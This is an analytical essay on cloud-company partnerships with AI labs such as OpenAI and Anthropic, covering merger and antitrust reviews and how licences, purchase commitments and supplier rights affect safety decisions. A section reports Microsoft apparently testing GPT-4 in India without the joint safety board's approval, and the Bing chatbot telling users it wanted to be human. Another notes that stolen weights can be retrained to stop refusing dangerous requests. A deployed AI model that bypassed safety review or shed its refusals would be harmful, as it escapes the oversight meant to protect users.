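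A cloud company can also come under merger law by hiring people. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) concluded that Microsoft's hiring of almost all of Inflection's staff, together with its rights to Inflection's IP, amounted to a takeover. The Bundeskartellamt lacked the power to review the deal only because too few people in Germany used Inflection's chatbot. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire everyone at OpenAI would have been similar, and ChatGPT had far more users, so Germany might have reviewed that deal even though the partnership itself had avoided review there.

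### The American study and what followed

US merger law can apply to a deal that doesn't give the buyer control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act can cover even a minority stock purchase if the deal may substantially lessen competition, though it exempts purely passive investments. The FTC's January 2025 study did not test the partnerships against that law, but it identified three possible harms.

The first concern is access to inputs. A cloud provider might reserve scarce chips for its partner, or be less willing to sell them to the partner's competitors. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to hire engineers. The second concern is lock-in through purchase commitments and specialised software. The third is sensitive information. According to the FTC, a provider may see its partner's finances, customer usage and chip designs, and could use them to develop competing products.

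The CMA had a related concern that exclusive rights to sell a lab's models could draw customers away from rival clouds. Suppose a bank buys $10 million a year of cloud services from Amazon and now also wants $1 million of OpenAI's models. If only Azure may sell the models, the bank might move everything there for convenience, and Amazon would lose $10 million of business because it could not offer them. This harm depends on customers choosing a cloud for its models, which the CMA noted in early 2025 was not yet a strong reason for their choice, although it might become one.

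All five FTC commissioners voted to let staff publish the study, but they disagreed about its warnings. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in the FTC's announcement that partnerships by big technology firms could "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, welcomed the information about the contracts but dissented from the section on their possible effects. She suggested studying whether agreements between AI companies could restrict free speech. Andrew Ferguson joined her statement and wrote one of his own. Three days later Ferguson, who had declined to endorse the study's main concerns, became chair and so would have led any follow-up.

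The Justice Department came closest to breaking up one of the partnerships. In November 2024, after a judge had found that Google illegally monopolised online search, the department asked the court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. The department was concerned that Google could use investments in AI companies to protect its search business, so it did not need to show that Google controlled Anthropic. It withdrew the request in March 2025, citing a risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments. Google kept its stake and in 2026 promised Anthropic up to $40 billion more.

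In October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers brought an antitrust suit against Microsoft, alleging that its exclusive agreement to supply OpenAI had kept computing scarce and made ChatGPT more expensive. The plaintiffs would have to show that the agreement, rather than the general shortage of chips, had raised the price, but they would not have to prove that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

US authorities have since looked at other parts of the AI industry. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes a reported FTC investigation of the chip designer Arm and a Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Concern about cloud companies remains,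 and Bologa quotes Gail Slater, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, on the risk that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products through prices or access to compute.

### Does merger law miss influence built from contracts?

Critics of merger law can point out that OpenAI was too small in Britain and Germany to attract a review when Microsoft first gained influence over it, and that this influence was no longer new by the time the lab became important. A cloud company that invests early and adds to its contracts gradually may therefore never face a full review, though acquiring the same influence all at once in 2023 could have led to one.

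Contracts are also harder for officials to see than share purchases. In October 2022, Google and Anthropic signed the first version of a side letter on Google's consultation rights. The CMA learned of those rights 18 months later, while it was investigating Amazon.

Merger law does take contracts into account. The CMA treated compute and IP as possible sources of control alongside votes, and found strong influence even though Microsoft could not appoint any directors. Its difficulty was that the influence was old. A rule that let authorities review old influence once a start-up had grown would address that more directly than redefining control, but an investor could then never be sure that a deal was safe from review.

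Authorities can also use the rest of competition law, which bans some exclusive agreements and abuses of a dominant position. The Bundeskartellamt pointed out that these rules apply fully to Microsoft and OpenAI because the law treats them as separate companies. After closing its merger review, the European Commission turned to antitrust rules, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. But antitrust cases can take years and usually come after a contract has taken effect, while a merger review can stop a deal before it changes the market.

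In the EU, even a full takeover can also escape review if the start-up has little revenue. The Commission can normally review a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Hugging Face, for example, has revenue of about $150 million a year. In 2024 seven member states asked the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's top court ruled that the Commission could not accept them from countries that lacked the power to review a deal themselves. Some countries can call in smaller deals for review under their own laws. Nvidia has challenged an EU review that began this way, and Bologa expects a ruling in December 2026.

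Mondaq's *The Draft Revised EU Merger Guidelines* describes a proposed framework for judging whether minority shareholdings without control harm competition. The framework would help officials consider such stakes when they review a merger. But guidelines cannot change the regulation, so a stake like Google's in Anthropic would still not be reviewable on its own.

Defenders argue that the partnerships created competitors. Vestager considered them pro-competitive in principle because they give labs the computing and money that labs need, though she warned that exclusive rights could strengthen already dominant companies. OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with Google's Gemini models and with Microsoft's own, and neither could have paid for its early training from sales.

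This is a strong argument for allowing the investments but a weaker one for allowing exclusivity. Anthropic raised billions from Amazon and Google without promising either exclusive supply. Microsoft took a greater risk by investing in OpenAI in 2019, before anyone knew that large language models would sell. It might have refused without exclusive terms. By January 2023, when Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed those terms, ChatGPT had removed much of that risk.

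The companies' later changes somewhat support the view that the market corrected itself. Microsoft gave up exclusive supply in January 2025 and exclusive sales in April 2026, though no authority ordered it to. OpenAI had become valuable enough for Oracle, SoftBank and Amazon to offer it alternatives. The exclusive terms evidently did not permanently shut out Microsoft's competitors, although Amazon had to wait almost seven years to sell OpenAI's main models.

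Regulators may still have contributed to the result. Microsoft gave up exclusive supply while the CMA was deciding whether it controlled OpenAI, and the change helped it avoid a full merger investigation. Earlier, Oxford Law Blogs (2024) linked antitrust pressure to Microsoft's departure from OpenAI's board and to reports that Apple would not take an observer seat. Neither company confirmed that motive, and OpenAI's need for more servers would be enough to explain the change in supply. But because the change began during an investigation, it is poor evidence that the market would have corrected itself without regulatory scrutiny.

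## How do the contracts affect safety decisions?

Competition authorities asked how much influence Microsoft, Amazon and Google had over the labs' commercial policy, but not whether a lab could still keep a dangerous model off the market. A licence can make that harder even if its holder has no control over the lab.

If only OpenAI has a model's weights, it can prevent a release by doing nothing. If Microsoft also has the weights and the right to use them, both companies have to withhold the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is dangerous and each company independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If either can release it alone, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one will. If both must approve, the chance of release falls to 1 percent. But joint approval also lets either company block a safe model by mistake. The companies would also rely on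 many of the same tests, so they would often make the same mistakes.

The published terms suggest the following division of power over an OpenAI model that Microsoft's licence covers:

| Decision | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Can delay its own products | Can delay its own products, and perhaps launches on other clouds, since OpenAI's products normally ship first on Azure |
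| Stop a release everywhere | Only if it withholds the model from Microsoft or Microsoft agrees | No |
| Release a model | Yes | Yes, unless an unpublished term requires OpenAI's approval |
| Withdraw a released model | From its own services | From Azure and its own products |

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created the Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to approve models jointly. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Their staff wrote detailed accounts of how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The board reviewed these accounts for several models, including GPT-4.

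Microsoft also ran its own review of the finished product. This was sensible because a search engine can filter a model's answers but can also expose the model to problems that earlier tests missed. Microsoft's description of the joint process does not cover how the board voted, or what would happen if one company went ahead without the board's approval.

### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval for the test, according to the NZ Herald. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

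Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this, saying the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. A version of the article copied by The Lowdown Blog (2024) says Shaw "initially denied" the claims, which implies that Microsoft later changed its answer. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the test had used GPT-4 and had bypassed the board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

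Accounts from Kokotajlo and The New Yorker make it likely that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public without the board's approval. Kokotajlo's was second-hand, but The New Yorker's drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Microsoft had the model and the servers, so it did not need OpenAI's help to start the test. OpenAI could have complained or threatened to withhold its next model, but in 2022 it was hoping Microsoft would invest up to $10 billion more.

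OpenAI also warned Microsoft before the public launch of Bing Chat in February 2023. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had flagged "inaccurate or bizarre" responses from the early model. The decision to launch was Microsoft's, and it went ahead despite the warning. The chatbot told some users that it wanted to be human. Microsoft said that it had tested the chatbot with OpenAI, released it first as a limited preview, and restricted the length of conversations.

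### "Appropriate safety guardrails"

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that Microsoft's licence would cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The wording leaves unclear whether the guardrails must exist before Microsoft receives a model or only when Microsoft uses it.

Whether Microsoft must have protections in place before it receives a model affects who would have to go to court. If OpenAI may withhold the model until Microsoft has suitable protections, Microsoft must sue to get it, and the model stays with OpenAI in the meantime. If Microsoft receives the model first and promises to use it safely, OpenAI must sue to stop a careless release, and the release could happen before a judge hears the case. The panel that was to verify AGI had no announced role in judging the protections, and the public could not normally enforce them.

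The licence terms that OpenAI announced in April 2026 do not repeat the phrase, though the condition may survive in the full contract. But if Willison is right that the AGI clause no longer applies, the companies may no longer have an agreed way to decide when a model counts as "post-AGI". They could then disagree about whether the guardrails apply.

### A second copy of the weights

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. The thief can also train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. If each company holding the weights has a 2 percent chance of having them stolen in any year, the chance of at least one theft over seven years is about 13 percent with one holder and 25 percent with two.

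OpenAI's models already run in Microsoft's data centres, so Azure would be a target even without a licence. The licence also makes targets of the people who may open, copy and modify the files, and of the computers they use to do so. Microsoft appears to have kept the number of these people small. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* cites a 2023 report that only a select few teams could see OpenAI's code and weights, and that some Microsoft researchers complained about the restriction.

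If a company only hosts a lab's model, the lab can reduce the risk by encrypting the weights so that the company's staff cannot read them. Encryption is much less practical if the company has a right to modify the model. Even with encryption, each additional cloud gives attackers another target, so Anthropic has to trust the security of every company that runs Claude.

A second holder can also keep using a model after the lab has withdrawn it. If OpenAI discovered a serious flaw in 2028 and withdrew a model from ChatGPT, the published terms would not require Microsoft to remove it from Azure. Microsoft would have good reasons to remove it, including its reputation and possible lawsuits, but the decision would be Microsoft's.

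### Do purchase commitments make it harder to pause?

A lab's promise to buy computing can affect safety without giving the supplier any say over its models. For Anthropic, the argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic must make large minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity.
2. If it paused development, it would lose revenue as customers moved to competitors' newer models.
3. Because the payments are fixed, it would save little by pausing.
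4. It could therefore run short of money.
5. Directors who expect this will want stronger evidence of danger before they agree to a pause.

The first step is well documented. Zinner quotes the filing's statement that the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft apply "regardless of actual usage". The second step depends on what Anthropic pauses. It would lose customers gradually if it stopped training new models but kept selling Claude, whereas withdrawing Claude would end the revenue at once.

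A commitment to buy computing can make it more expensive for a lab to pause for safety. Suppose a pause would lose a lab $30 billion in sales. If the lab could cancel $20 billion of computing, the net cost would be $10 billion. If it had to pay for the computing anyway, the pause would cost the full $30 billion, three times as much.

The fourth step is weaker than the size of Anthropic's commitments suggests. After its listing, Anthropic had about $264 billion in cash, investments and unused credit, if its share sales raised what it expected. Suppose it paused, and its revenue stayed at $68 billion for a year and then halved every year. Under the payment schedule in its filing, Anthropic would run out of money in the fourth year. This estimate leaves out salaries and other costs, and assumes that lenders would not withdraw their credit. Even so, Anthropic could afford to hold back a model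 for several months while it fixed a safety problem, though not to stop alone for many years.

A pause could also cost Anthropic some of the financing its suppliers have promised. Zinner explains that Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. These conditions reward Anthropic for growing and for taking more servers. The sums are small compared with the cash Anthropic already has, but they would matter more late in a long pause.

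Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must also consider the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore accept a costly pause, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of them. But the company must still pay its suppliers. Kahn quotes its warning to investors: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

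Competition may discourage a pause more than the cloud bills do. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow development on its own and thinks any slowdown must cover the whole industry. Even a lab with no purchase commitments would lose customers if it paused while its competitors continued. The commitments make that loss harder to absorb.

#### What Anthropic could do with the capacity

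Anthropic could use the servers for safety work during a pause. It has to pay for the capacity, but the published terms don't require it to train a more powerful model. It could test existing models, study how they work, or look for better ways to monitor them. The payments would still use up Anthropic's cash, but they would buy something useful.

Anthropic could recover some of the money by selling the capacity, if the contracts allow it. Demand was strong in 2026, and SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that, if Anthropic left, its capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. But the most likely buyers are other AI developers, so Anthropic might finance its pause by helping a competitor train the kind of model it had decided was too dangerous. If every lab paused together, Anthropic would lose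 fewer customers, but there would be far more spare servers than buyers.

Anthropic could also cancel or renegotiate its contracts. Ending the SpaceX agreements would save about $37 billion a year once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, though neither agreement allows notice of termination before 2027. Some other commitments are conditional or cancellable. Amazon and Google have firmer contracts, but they own large stakes in Anthropic and might rather be paid late than see it fail. They would be most willing to wait if they could rent the servers to somebody else or wanted them for their own models.

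These options make a pause of a few months manageable but help much less with one that lasts for years. A contract could let a lab postpone its minimum payments when it stops work for safety reasons. The supplier would want an independent expert to confirm the reason, since a lab with falling sales could otherwise claim a safety problem to avoid its bills. None of the published terms includes such a right.

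### Can a supplier withdraw on safety grounds?

After SpaceX agreed to rent servers to Anthropic in May 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had kept the right to take them back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, points out that the announcement of the deal did not mention this right and that it is unclear whether the contract does. SpaceX did not file the contract with its prospectus, arguing that it was an ordinary business agreement on which the company did not substantially depend.

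The clause may soon matter little, because from early 2027 SpaceX can give 90 days' notice without proving that Claude has harmed anyone. It would be useful to SpaceX mainly before then, or if it let SpaceX take the servers back in less than 90 days.

Musk has also given a commercial reason for wanting an exit. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as writing that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". SpaceX told the regulator that it could use the capacity for its own models if the agreements ended. If SpaceX took servers from Anthropic, citing safety, and gave them to its Grok models, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the real reason was safety or its own need for compute.

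No public description of Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft mentions a term letting the supplier end the contract because a model is dangerous. The suppliers' rights to end these contracts are not public. Cloud companies' standard terms usually allow them to suspend customers for illegal or harmful use, but a customer as large as Anthropic may have negotiated different terms.

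A cloud provider's right to withdraw service could restrain a reckless lab, but a provider that competes with the lab could also use it to interrupt careful work or to demand a higher price for continuing service. The right would be safer if an independent body first had to find a specific danger, and if the provider could not use the freed servers for its own models.

### Cloud providers as a point of regulation

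Governments could use cloud companies to find out who is training powerful models. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips in one place or linked by very fast connections, and few companies can supply them. Under the usual proposal, a cloud provider would verify the identities of its large customers, as a bank does, and tell the government when one of them used more than a set amount of computing power. The US Commerce Department proposed a version of this rule for foreign customers in January 2024.

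About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 30 days at 40 percent of their top speed, perform roughly 10²⁶ calculations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set that number as the threshold above which developers had to report their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A provider can count chips and hours without reading the customer's code, but it may not be able to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one for users. A lab could divide its work among several clouds so that no single provider saw all of it. Cloud companies would see even less under Anthropic's plan to lease chips and place them in dedicated buildings. To track all of a lab's computing, the government would have to combine reports from providers, data-centre operators and the labs.

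In its 2023 paper, Microsoft supported a related idea, an internationally coordinated licensing system for highly capable models, with close exchange of information between licence holders and regulators. A large company may find such rules easier to meet than a start-up would, so Microsoft's support does not show that the rules are strict.

The cloud companies' investments create a conflict of interest. If Amazon's report could delay Anthropic's next model, Amazon might lose money on its shares, its cloud sales and its marketplace. It would have no such reason to be lenient with a lab it had no stake in. The information could also help Amazon's own AI team. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft trains a model in its own data centres, it is both the developer and the provider that should report it.

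Automatic reports at a fixed threshold would reduce the conflict by giving the provider less discretion. Inspectors could compare the reports with electricity use and chip purchases. Somebody who does not profit from the outcome should decide whether a training run is dangerous.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's cloud partners

A government can also use suppliers to punish a lab for its safety rules. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department were negotiating the military's use of Claude. The talks broke down over mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27, and Anthropic did not agree to his terms.

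President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that he gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider. The US had previously reserved this designation for companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*.

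Taken literally, Hegseth's statement threatened Anthropic's survival. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, and they would have had to choose between that business and Anthropic, which relied on them for servers and much of its revenue. Having three large suppliers would not have protected Anthropic, because the order would have applied to all three.

The formal notice was much narrower. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei said it covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Defense Department and keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Google and Amazon made similar statements, according to KQ2.

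In a statement reproduced by Spiegelstuff (2026), Amazon also said it was helping customers with defence work to move from Claude "to alternatives running on AWS". Amazon could therefore keep those customers even as Anthropic lost them. The defence company Lockheed Martin said it would look to other models and expected little disruption, because it did not depend on any single supplier.

The cloud companies kept doing business with Anthropic. By the end of April, Amazon and Google had promised it billions of dollars more, and in May SpaceX, itself a military contractor, agreed to rent it servers. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic kept its limits on military use but lost government work for months before the ruling. Its access to the largest clouds depended on how broadly the Pentagon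 chose to apply the order and how lawyers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft interpreted it.
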